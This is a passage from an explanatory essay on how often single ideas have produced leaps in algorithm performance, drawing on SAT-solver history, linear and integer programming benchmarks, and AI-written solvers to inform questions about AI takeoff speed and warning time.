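# How often single ideas have produced leaps in algorithm performance, and what that implies for AI takeoff

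## What a single-insight leap is and how it is measured

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list of names or finding the shortest route between two towns. Algorithms improve over time, occasionally by so much that a new one may finish in a second what an old one took an hour to do on the same computer. A single-insight leap is a sudden gain of this kind, far above the earlier trend, that comes from one new idea. In gradual progress, by contrast, small improvements by many people add up over years.

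Whether large insights or small improvements are more common matters for AI because better algorithms help make AI better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithmic advances, computing power and data as the three inputs that drive progress at the frontier. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether progress in algorithms is "smooth or lumpy", and how much of it comes from large insights and how much from later tinkering. The answer bears on how abruptly AI might pass human ability and on who gets there first, since a small group could pull far ahead by finding one very large insight but not by finding one small improvement among hundreds.

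Some people expect a single very large insight. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, calls their reasoning the "one algorithm" argument (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). If intelligence is at bottom simple, researchers might find it in very few steps, perhaps one, and since it is valuable, each step would bring a huge gain. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people have invented plenty of simple things, yet jumps in technology are rare. It would take the argument seriously if there were both a strong reason to think intelligence unusually simple and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps. The history of algorithms can supply evidence on the second point.

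Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic definition is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* objects that both endpoints are hard to pin down, and proposes asking how many years' worth of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year. A fast takeoff does not require a leap. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate questions, and Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* argues that takeoff could last less than a year with no sudden kink in the curve.

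Warning time is the interval between the first public sign of a coming capability and its arrival. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes the worry about whether people will see AGI coming from the worry about whether they will then have time to react. A leap leaves less time, but a visible one also warns people if it comes early enough.

### Running time, benchmarks and fixed hardware

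Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by its worst-case running time, the number of steps it needs on the slowest input of a given size, n. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of a method that sorts 1,000 file names in 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500. As n grows, the n² term becomes much larger than the n term, so computer scientists drop the n term and the factor of 0.5 and write O(n²). This means that for large inputs the number of steps is at most some constant times n².

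Better sorting methods need on the order of n log n steps. For a list of one million items, n² is a trillion, while n log n (with the logarithm to base 2) is about 20 million, or some 50,000 times fewer. At a billion steps per second, n² steps would take about 17 minutes and n log n steps about a fiftieth of a second. With a thousand items, the ratio falls to about 100. The gain from an algorithmic improvement therefore depends on the size of the problem. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson calculate a gain of 15-fold at a hundred items and about 4 million-fold at a hundred million.

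A large constant C can cancel this gain. If the n log n method's constant were 50,000 times larger than its rival's, the method would be no faster at a million items. Similarly, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published an algorithm in 1990 for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, with a better bound than its predecessors. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented it or its successors, because the constants are so large. Sherry and Thompson regard this case as an exception. In the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the step counts, constants showed virtually no systematic growth.

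A worst-case bound also doesn't show how a program performs on the inputs people actually have. Measuring that requires a benchmark, a fixed set of problems or tests on which people compare programs. But Grace warns that developers focus on whatever is easy to measure, so a benchmark score may rise faster than the broader ability people care about.

Computers also became much faster over the same decades, so a record set on a new machine reflects both better hardware and better algorithms. A fixed-hardware comparison separates the two by running old and new programs on the same machine and the same problems. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) made this comparison for programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula. They used 200 problems and allowed 900 seconds for each. On a computer from 2019, the 1996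 solver Grasp solved 76 problems and the 2016 solver Glucose solved 188. On a computer from 1999, Grasp solved 73 and Glucose solved 106.

Twenty years of hardware progress thus let Grasp solve three more problems, though other old solvers gained more; siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The newer software solved 112 more problems than Grasp on one machine and 33 more on the other, so even a fixed-hardware comparison depends on which hardware is used. Fichte and colleagues accept that nobody can entirely separate the effects of hardware and software, since programmers tune their solvers to the chips of the day.

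### The years-ahead measure

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation, whatever the cause. It measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress appeared. This makes fields with different rates of progress comparable, since a doubling of speed that is normal for a year in one field would be remarkable in another.

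AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure. For each new data point, a researcher picks the stretch of earlier history that looks like a single trend, decides whether it is linear or exponential, and takes the average rate of progress over that stretch. The rest is arithmetic:

years ahead = (new level − last level) ÷ yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a trend has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the levels. If the trend had instead been growing by a third of one percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at 600, the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

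The formula subtracts the elapsed time so that catching up doesn't count as a leap. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the result is zero. AI Impacts also excludes points with fewer than two predecessors, because there is no trend to compare them with, and treats the first appearance of a thing separately, because going from none to one always counts as infinitely many years of progress.

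Discontinuities of 10 to 100 years are "moderate" and those of 100 years or more are "large", so the 95-year example is just short of large. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a departure from a noisy, short or sparse trend is less surprising because many continuations were plausible, so the jump has to be bigger to fall clearly outside them. Computer chess ratings, by contrast, rose so evenly that she noticed a point only four years ahead of the trend, though it was well below the ten-year threshold.

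The assumed shape of the trend can affect the measured size of a leap more than the data does. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that naval ships had been following.

The measure also makes leaps harder to register in fast-moving fields. Ten years of progress is a fourfold improvement where programs improve by 15% a year, but a thousandfold improvement where they double every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which the length of the software tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. On that trend, a tenfold jump would startle anyone who worked with the systems but would equal less than two years of progress, and a ten-year discontinuity would need a jump of about 140,000-fold. AI could therefore produce some very unpleasant surprises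 without a ten-year discontinuity.

### How the choice of metric creates or hides a leap

Suppose a new version of a solver comes out each year, ten times as fast as the last, and a benchmark has 200 problems that all take the solver about equally long. The time limits in the table come from real studies. Fichte and colleagues used a limit of 900 seconds, and *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000.

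| Version | Seconds per problem | Logarithm of seconds (base 10) | Solved within 900 seconds | Solved within 5,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Measured in seconds, the second version saves 9,000 seconds, and the next two save 990 between them. On a logarithmic scale, every version is an equal improvement, so there is no leap. If we count solved problems instead, the total jumps suddenly, and the time limit alone determines whether that happens at the second version or the third. Real benchmarks show a more gradual rise because they mix easy and hard problems, which come under the limit at different times. In the SAT competitions that Grace examined, difficulty ranged over about six orders of magnitude. A logarithmic scale is the sensible default for running times, since a tenfold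 gain counts the same wherever it occurs.

Thresholds of this kind cause jumps outside computing too. Aeroplanes grew faster year by year from 1903, but until 1919 none could fly the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first nonstop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record rose suddenly even though aeroplanes had gained their speed gradually. Grace counts this as a large, robust discontinuity, though it did not need a new idea in 1919.

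### Three tests and four verdicts

A gain counts as a single-insight leap if it passes three tests:

1. One idea accounts for most of the gain.
2. The gain arrives within about two years.
3. The gain is worth at least ten years of the earlier trend or, where no trend exists, at least a tenfold speedup on fixed hardware.

The first is the hardest to apply. The best evidence comes from switching the idea off in a finished program and rerunning the benchmark. Because speedups multiply, the fairest way to divide credit is by logarithms. An idea that gives a twentyfold speedup by itself then accounts for about 65% of a hundredfold gain. Often nobody has done the experiment. Biere and colleagues ran thirty years of SAT solvers on the same hardware and saw performance jumps roughly every three to five years, but left isolating the ideas behind them for later. Specialists disagree about whether the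 field has had a recent breakthrough.

The two-year window is somewhat arbitrary, but a much narrower one would be useless where the main evidence is a competition held every year or two. The tenfold fallback in the third test is also rough. It is stricter than the ten-year rule in a field that improves by 15% a year, and far looser in one that doubles every year.

A case that passes all three tests is a single-insight leap. In a bundled leap, the gain is sudden and large enough, but several ideas arrived together and none accounts for most of it. A theory-only leap is a large improvement in a proven bound on running time that brought little or no practical gain when it appeared, even if people found a use for it later. Everything else is gradual progress, including very large gains that took a decade to build up. Bundled leaps can surprise people as much as single-insight leaps, so the two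 have similar implications for warning time, but they differ on whether one lucky discovery is enough to cause a leap.

### From verdicts to rates

Forecasters can use verdicts on past cases by counting them to get a base rate. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, defines a base rate as a measure of how common something is in a population, or how often it has happened over some period. A forecaster must first choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable, and *Multitudinous outside views* points out that there is no clear way to judge that choice. For example, a future advance in AI might be more like a new SAT solver or more like the telegraph.

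The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested using more than one reference class and thinking harder if their statistics disagree. *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (Conversable Economist, 2023) reports this advice, which Kahneman credited in spirit to the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. For leaps in algorithms, one class is the handful of fields where people have measured programs carefully for decades, and a wider one covers technologies of every kind.

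Both are likely to overstate how often leaps occur. AI Impacts looked for trends that people already suspected of jumping, and describes its results as a loose upper bound. Famous algorithms are a similarly biased sample. Grace advises trusting competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems chosen early more than those chosen once the progress was known.

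## SAT solving

In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a program has to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Suppose a host wants at least one of Ann and Bob at dinner, Ann won't come without Cat, and Bob and Cat refuse to sit at the same table. If A stands for "Ann comes", B for "Bob comes" and C for "Cat comes", the conditions form three clauses:

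(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

The host can invite Ann and Cat, or Bob alone. Three variables allow only eight guest lists, so checking them all is easy. Three hundred variables allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and industrial formulas often have far more variables.

Companies solve such formulas to find errors. A chip designer can write a formula that is true exactly when some input makes a circuit give a wrong output. If a solver proves that nothing satisfies the formula, the circuit has no such error. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also lists software analysis, planning and cryptography as uses.

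Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every formula would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows of such a method, and progress has instead come on the formulas that people want to solve in practice.

### Backtracking, clause learning and Chaff

The standard method of the early 1990s was DPLL, which dates from 1962 and is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. In the dinner example, it might guess that Ann comes. The second clause then forces Cat to come and the third forces Bob to stay away, so one guess settles everything. If the consequences make a clause false, which is called a conflict, the program undoes its latest guess and tries the opposite value. If both values of the first guess fail, the formula has no solution.

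DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not X or not Y or Z) and (not Y or not Z). DPLL guesses that X is true, makes forty guesses about unrelated variables, and then guesses that Y is true. The first clause now forces Z to be true and the second forces it to be false. The guesses about X and Y alone caused this conflict, but DPLL may run into it again under each of the about one trillion other combinations of the forty guesses.

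Grasp, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published in 1996, traces each conflict back to the guesses that caused it. In this example, it would add the clause (not X or not Y), jump back over the forty irrelevant guesses, and set Y to false. The learned clause rules out the same conflict everywhere else in the search. Solvers of this kind are now called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solvers.

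Chaff, published in 2001 by Matthew Moskewicz, Sharad Malik and others, kept clause learning and made the rest of the search much faster. Solvers spend most of their time working out the consequences of guesses, and a clause can force something only when all but one of its parts are false. Chaff therefore watches only two parts of each clause, neither of them yet false, and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It then looks for another part to watch. If it finds none, the other watched part must be true. The solver can thus ignore even a clause with a hundred parts most of the time, and it doesn't have to update the watched parts when it backtracks.

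Chaff also had a new rule for choosing the next guess, called VSIDS. Each variable has a score, which goes up when the variable appears in a newly learned clause, and all scores shrink regularly. Chaff guesses the variable with the highest score, so it concentrates on variables involved in recent conflicts. Grasp had tried to pick the guess that would satisfy the most clauses, which Biere and colleagues describe as taking a great deal of computation at each step.

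### Marques-Silva's table

Marques-Silva later timed solvers from different years on nine problems. Grace reproduces the results. These are the times in seconds for seven of the problems, with one column for each:

| Solver | ssa2670-136 | bf1355-638 | design_3 | design_1 | 4pipe_4_ooo | fifo8_300 | w08_15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posit (1994) | 13.57 | 310.93 | >1,800 | >1,800 | >1,800 | >1,800 | >1,800 |
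| Grasp (1996) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 3.93 | 34.55 | >1,800 | >1,800 | >1,800 |
| Chaff (2003) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 17.47 | 348.5 | >1,800 |
| MiniSat (2003) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 110.97 | 53.66 | 99.1 |
| PicoSAT (2008) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 44.95 | 39.31 | 71.89 |

Grasp was about 15,000 times as fast as Posit, a DPLL solver, on bf1355-638 and about 60 times as fast on ssa2670-136. It failed to solve five of the nine problems within 1,800 seconds. Chaff solved two of those five, MiniSat solved one more, and no solver finished the other two within the time limit. If we count each of Grasp's timeouts as 1,800 seconds, Chaff was on average at least 15 times as fast as Grasp on the six problems Chaff solved (a geometric mean, with individual gains ranging from none to a hundredfold).

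Grace could not tell whether Marques-Silva ran every solver on the same machine or each on a machine from its own time. An earlier table by Marques-Silva includes two of the problems above, and its 1994 and 1996 times for them are three to six times longer. For example, the 1994 time for bf1355-638 is 1,805 seconds in the earlier table and 311 in this one. This could be because Marques-Silva reran the old solvers on a newer computer for the later table, though the two tables may use different solvers. Hardware could explain little of the 15,000-fold gain, since no computer became thousands of times faster between 1994 and 1996, but it could explain a good part of a 15-fold gain between 1996 and 2003.

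The choice of problems is a bigger worry. Marques-Silva picked the problems in the earlier table to illustrate how fast solvers had progressed, and three of them reappear in the later table.

Grace's own figures from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 show much slower progress. She compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. On average, a problem took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year (her summary gives 5–15%, depending on the type of problem). Times fell faster on harder problems, by 24% a year on those that had taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9% on those that had taken under a second. At 19% a year, ten years of progress is about an eightfold speedup, and the drop from 310.93 seconds to 0.02 would have taken 46 years.

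Both sets of figures could still be right. The competition data begin six years after Chaff, so they can't show whether clause learning was a leap. Grace's averages also leave out problems that nobody solved in the earlier year, so they would miss gains like the biggest ones in Marques-Silva's data, which came when a solver finished a problem that earlier solvers couldn't.

### Old and new solvers on the same machine

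The Time Leap Challenge of 2020 compared a software team, which ran new SAT solvers on a 1999 computer, with a hardware team, which ran old solvers on a 2019 computer. The software team's three solvers, from 2016 and 2019, each solved between 77 and 106 of the 200 problems. The hardware team's three solvers, from 1996 to 2003, each solved between 71 and 93. Counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved, each team reached 124. This suggests that about two decades of better software improved performance roughly as much as two decades of better hardware.

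Fichte and colleagues found that Grasp beat zChaff, a version of Chaff, on both machines, which counts against the view that Chaff was a leap. But they did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. Biere and colleagues, who call the experiment "bogus", found that Grasp and zChaff had both declared an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, along with other contradictory answers. They say that correcting the errors makes the new solvers look much better.

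The experiment also included solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote each generation of the method in the same plain style. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's DPLL solver finished 4 problems and his clause-learning solver finished 98. This comparison is cleaner than one between Posit and Grasp because one person wrote both programs. It still doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning, because CDCL solvers also use later ideas such as watching two parts of each clause.

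The SAT Museum covers far more solvers and problems. Biere and colleagues repaired competition winners from 1992 to 2022 until none gave a contradictory answer, then tested them on six sets of competition problems, using identical 2016 hardware. A later talk, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), added two solvers, Posit and the 2023 winner, and a seventh set of problems. The table gives the number of problems solved in five of the sets.

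| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2019 set (400) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 2 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 51 |
| Posit (1995) | 7 | 20 | 28 | 24 | 30 |
| Grasp (1997) | 3 | 35 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 32 | 47 | 87 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 48 | 125 | 48 | 77 | 62 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 61 | 153 | 133 | 135 | 110 |
| MiniSat with SatELite (2005) | 64 | 156 | 135 | 148 | 110 |
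| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 178 | 190 | 141 |
| Glucose (2011) | 75 | 212 | 187 | 191 | 165 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 217 | 237 | 181 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 258 | 276 | 220 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 79 | 235 | 247 | 272 | 285 |

Grasp did remarkably badly, solving fewer problems than the 1992 winner, Boehm1, on every set from 2019 onwards, and fewer than Posit on six of the seven sets. Some old programs fail for reasons unrelated to their algorithms, such as built-in limits on the length of a clause. On the 2022 set, Posit stopped early without an answer on 142 problems. Grasp ran out of time on all 393 problems it failed to solve, so such limits don't explain its failures. Chaff beat Grasp on all seven sets.

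Clause learning is best classed as part of a bundled leap, dated to 2001. On a few industrial problems, Grasp would pass all three tests for a single-insight leap, and someone who cared only about such problems could reasonably call clause learning one. On broad benchmarks, though, Grasp was no better than the DPLL solvers it was supposed to replace. The general gain came five years later with Chaff, which added faster propagation and a better guessing rule at the same time. The size of the leap is less certain than its existence, because the 15-fold figure comes from a handful of problems on unknown hardware, and the Museum counts solved problems rather than speedups.

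### Two decades without a breakthrough?

Sakallah and Marques-Silva, the inventors of Grasp, have both argued that SAT solving has had no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues, who cite a 2019 talk by Marques-Silva and remarks by Sakallah at a 2023 seminar, built the SAT Museum partly to refute this claim. They conclude that solvers "are getting faster and faster", although yearly progress was mostly slow between jumps.

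The largest rise after Chaff came between BerkMin in 2003 and MiniSat in 2005, when the number of problems solved in the 2019 set rose from 48 to 133. The Museum's counts suggest that preprocessing was not the main cause, although Biere and colleagues attribute a jump around this time to it. Preprocessing simplifies a formula before the search begins, for instance by merging clauses so that a variable disappears. SatELite did this for MiniSat, and the pair won the 2005 competition by a big margin. But on five of the seven sets, MiniSat with SatELite came within five problems of MiniSat alone. It did better on the 2022 set and worse on the 2021 set, where it solved 118 problems to MiniSat's 141. In the Time Leap Challenge, a preprocessor raised Knuth's DPLL solver from 4 problems to 45 but the clause-learning solver only from 98 to 104. Preprocessing seems to help a weak solver far more than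 a strong one, and counts as gradual progress.

MiniSat itself shortened learned clauses, refined VSIDS and streamlined the bookkeeping, so at most it was another bundled leap. In Marques-Silva's table, the 2003 version was at least 18 times as fast as Chaff on one problem but took six times as long on another, which falls short of a general tenfold gain. MiniSat therefore also counts as gradual progress, though it would count as a leap under a somewhat looser threshold.

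Later jumps were smaller and had mixed causes. Biere and colleagues attribute the jump between 2016 and 2020 to three changes. Solvers began to use local search, which starts from a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time. They also began to periodically reset the values they try first, and they eliminated variables more aggressively. The talk concludes that features "develop independently and excel when merged".

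Biere and colleagues are right that solvers kept improving. Kissat solved about twice as many problems in the 2022 set as MiniSat, a solver from 15 years earlier. Sakallah and Marques-Silva can also be right that there was no breakthrough, if a breakthrough means a single idea with an effect like Chaff's.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond competitions. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they organise or enter the competitions themselves, and that developers tune new solvers on old competition problems. They argue that new solvers also win on problem sets their developers had never seen. But a study co-written by Marques-Silva tested the winners of 2016 to 2020 on optimisation tasks in which a program calls the solver repeatedly. It found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of problems. On a different task with repeated calls, the newer solver CaDiCaL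 beat MiniSat by a large margin. Participants at a Dagstuhl seminar on automated reasoning agreed that no universal method guarantees a fair and robust comparison.

The 2023 competition illustrates the difficulty. The winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 53 more of that year's problems than the 2022 winner did, but nine fewer of the 2022 problems. Its main novelty was a better way to break ties in a technique, about a decade old, that adds variables to make a formula more compact. Entrants supply many of the problems, and Biere and colleagues wonder whether several teams had submitted problems that suited this kind of technique.

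### Recent competitions and AI-written solvers

Recent winners of the SAT Competition have mostly been variants of Kissat. In 2024, a new version of Kissat took all three first places in the main track, and the distant runners-up were descendants of earlier versions (University of Freiburg, *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*). In 2025, the top three were again Kissat variants, which solved 327, 321 and 317 of the 400 problems (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025).

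The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma and solved 276 problems, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a competing research group. Satsuma looks for symmetries, such as variables that could swap places without changing the formula, and adds clauses so that the solver doesn't search several equivalent cases. This technique, called symmetry breaking, is not new, and a Satsuma–Kissat pair entered in 2025 without reaching the top three. The organisers used different problems and machines, so the lower count doesn't mean that solvers got worse.

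The parallel tracks show that extra hardware now helps little. The solver Mallob, also using Satsuma, solved 300 problems with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per problem. With 800 cores and 200 seconds per problem, five times as much computation, it solved 301.

AI systems have also begun to rewrite solvers. Yu and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, built a system called SATLUTION in which AI agents edited the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one agent planned changes and another wrote them. A fixed set of programs then checked the new solver's answers and timed it on the 400 problems from 2024. The researchers then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 problems, which the agents had not used. The best version solved 347, while the official winner solved 334 on the same machines. SATLUTION did not compete officially, so this is the researchers'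 own comparison.

The gain of 13 problems, or 4%, came mostly from tuning and recombination. Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents made obvious improvements such as combining the strengths of the five starting solvers. Many of the later changes let the solver adjust its own settings as it ran, such as how much effort to spend shortening clauses. Others added an existing symmetry-breaking tool or stored the watch lists more compactly. The agents also tried new ways of choosing which clause to learn from a conflict, but the overall benefit was modest. Yu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any one change, because the more than 10,000 lines of new code had become too entangled.

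People still supplied much of the direction. Yu and colleagues found that the agents were good at concrete programming but lacked specialist knowledge "at the idea level", so the researchers steered the strategy in later cycles. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and agents using newer models may need less help.

Two other systems work on a smaller scale. AutoSAT, by Sun and others, has language models write the rules of thumb that guide a solver. It beat MiniSat, including versions with tuned settings, on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but beat Kissat on only 4. AutoModSAT, described in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), tailors such rules to a particular family of problems, which experts otherwise do by hand.

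All of this counts as gradual progress, but SATLUTION took only a few weeks and less than $20,000. Yu and colleagues estimate that comparable work by human experts would take several person-months. AI could therefore speed up SAT solving considerably without a new idea on the scale of clause learning.

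## Linear and integer programming

Linear programming means finding the best plan when profits, costs and limits all grow in proportion to the quantities in the plan. Oil companies were using it commercially by 1960, and airlines, manufacturers and power companies use it now. It has a longer record than SAT solving, and researchers have rerun old versions of its software on newer machines. There are three very different methods for solving these problems, one of which was a famous theoretical breakthrough that hardly anyone used. Integer programming, a harder version of the problem, had a sudden gain of about tenfold in 1998.

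### Tables and cabinets

Suppose a carpenter has 24 planks and 6 days. A table takes 6 planks and 1 day and earns £500. A cabinet takes 4 planks and 2 days and earns £400. With t tables and c cabinets, the linear program is:

- maximise 500t + 400c
- planks: 6t + 4c ≤ 24
- days: t + 2c ≤ 6
- t ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0

On a graph, each limit rules out everything on one side of a straight line. The remaining plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3), where the first number is tables and the second is cabinets. Profit rises steadily in one direction, so one of the corners must be at least as good as every other plan. The best corner is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, which earns £2,100.

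But nobody will buy half a cabinet. An integer program adds the condition that all the variables are whole numbers, and a mixed-integer program adds it for only some of them. Rounding the earlier answer doesn't work here. Rounding up to 3 tables and 2 cabinets would take 26 planks, which is too many, and rounding down to 3 tables and 1 cabinet would earn £1,900, less than the £2,000 from 4 tables and no cabinets. In general, integer programming is at least as hard as SAT.

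### How the three methods move

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to corner along the region's edges. From (0, 0) it might go to (4, 0), which earns £2,000, and then to (3, 1.5). Both neighbours of that corner earn less, so the method stops there. Because the region has no dents, a corner that earns more than its neighbours also earns more than every other corner.

Large problems have an enormous number of corners. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which a standard version of the simplex method visits all 2ⁿ corners, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 variables. The method hardly ever does this on real problems. It is still much faster than theory can explain, according to *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (Huiberts, 2026).

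The ellipsoid method starts with an ellipse that contains the whole region of allowed plans and tests the plan at the centre. If that plan breaks a limit, the method discards the half of the ellipse where plans break that limit by even more. If the plan is allowed, the method discards the half with lower profits. It then draws the smallest ellipse around the remaining half and repeats the test. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that this method solves any linear program in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. No version of the simplex method had such a guarantee.

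Narendra Karmarkar's method of 1984 travels through the inside of the region. At each step it redraws the region so that the current plan is near the middle, moves towards higher profit, and then undoes the redrawing. Later interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, keep away from the edges by adding a penalty. For the carpenter, they would maximise

500t + 400c + w × [log t + log c + log(24 − 6t − 4c) + log(6 − t − 2c)]

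Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the plan approaches one edge of the region. When the weight w is very large, the best plan is near the middle of the region, at about 1.2 tables and 1 cabinet. When w is 100, the best plan is about 3.1 tables and 1 cabinet. When w is 10, it is about 3.06 tables and 1.38 cabinets, which makes a profit of £2,080. As w shrinks towards zero, the plan approaches the best corner. Even very large problems usually need only a few dozen steps, though each step takes a lot of computation.

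### A breakthrough that nobody used

Khachiyan's method was so slow because its ellipses shrink very little at each step when a problem has many variables. With two variables, each new ellipse has about 23% less area than the last, and one more decimal digit of accuracy takes about 18 steps. With 100 variables, each step removes only 0.5% of the volume, and one more digit takes about 46,000 steps. The ellipses shrink at much the same rate on easy problems as on hard ones, so the method nearly always performs close to its worst case. The simplex method has a far worse worst case but almost never reaches it in practice.

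The ellipsoid method is a very clear example of a leap in theory only. Bixby (2012) writes in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that people "quickly abandoned" it for practical computation. He adds that the result was not a surprise, since theorists already had reasons to expect a polynomial method, but that it had important consequences for other parts of the theory.

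Karmarkar's method had a much better bound than Khachiyan's and was usable in practice. It arrived in the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of work on the simplex method, when the general feeling was that computers would get faster but the software had matured. Yet an airline model with only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables still counted as unsolvable.

AT&T's KORBX system, the first attempt to sell Karmarkar's idea, largely failed. Researchers noticed that his method was closely related to older work on logarithmic penalties, which led to a better family of barrier methods. The leading barrier program, OB1, became generally available around 1991. By then simplex solvers had also improved. Bixby credits Karmarkar's work with reviving interest in the simplex method and with some of the early development of CPLEX, a commercial solver first released in 1988.

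Most constraints in a large model involve only a few variables, and the new simplex codes used this to skip most of the arithmetic. They also made general use of the dual simplex method, which Carlton Lemke had proposed in 1954. It moves through plans that look too good because they violate some constraint, and stops at the first one that violates none. Bixby (2015) says in the slides for a later talk, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, that barrier methods "completely reset the bar" and that simplex methods unexpectedly kept pace.

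Interior-point methods therefore count as gradual progress. Seven years passed between Karmarkar's 1984 paper and the leading barrier code, and the simplex improvements made in those years were useful on their own. The new idea did transform linear programming, but much of the transformation came from people improving the simplex method in response.

### Software against hardware

Bixby measured how much the CPLEX linear programming code improved from 1988 to 2004. He solved each test model with the primal (ordinary) simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods and used the fastest time. On the same hardware, the software became about 3,300 times as fast. Computers became about 1,600 times as fast over the same years, so together they made solving these models over five million times as fast.

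Using the fastest of three methods somewhat overstates the gain, since users may not know in advance which will be fastest. Bixby acknowledges that people can dispute this choice. Still, the software gain is equivalent to 66% a year for sixteen years, in a field that experts had thought was mature. For SAT, Fichte and colleagues found that software and hardware contributed about equally to progress over two decades.

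A more dramatic figure is cited more often. In 2010 a report by President Obama's science advisers quoted the mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The report attributed this 43-million-fold speedup to processors that were about 1,000 times faster and algorithms that were about 43,000 times faster.

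The example almost certainly comes from one of Bixby's tests. In November 2002, Bixby began running the 1988 version of CPLEX on a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, using a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. It finished after 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. If a 1988 computer was 1,000 times slower, the 1988 version would have taken 82 years on it.

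So the 43,000-fold speedup was measured on fixed hardware, and the 82 years is an extrapolation from it. But this is one model, and its speedup is thirteen times the average that Bixby found over nearly the same period, so it is a poor guide to typical progress. Very large models with few variables per constraint probably gained most from the new simplex codes. The example also doesn't show a leap from a single insight, because all three versions used Dantzig's primal simplex method and the gain came in two large steps, about 480-fold by 1997 and another 90-fold by 2003.

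### Branching and cutting

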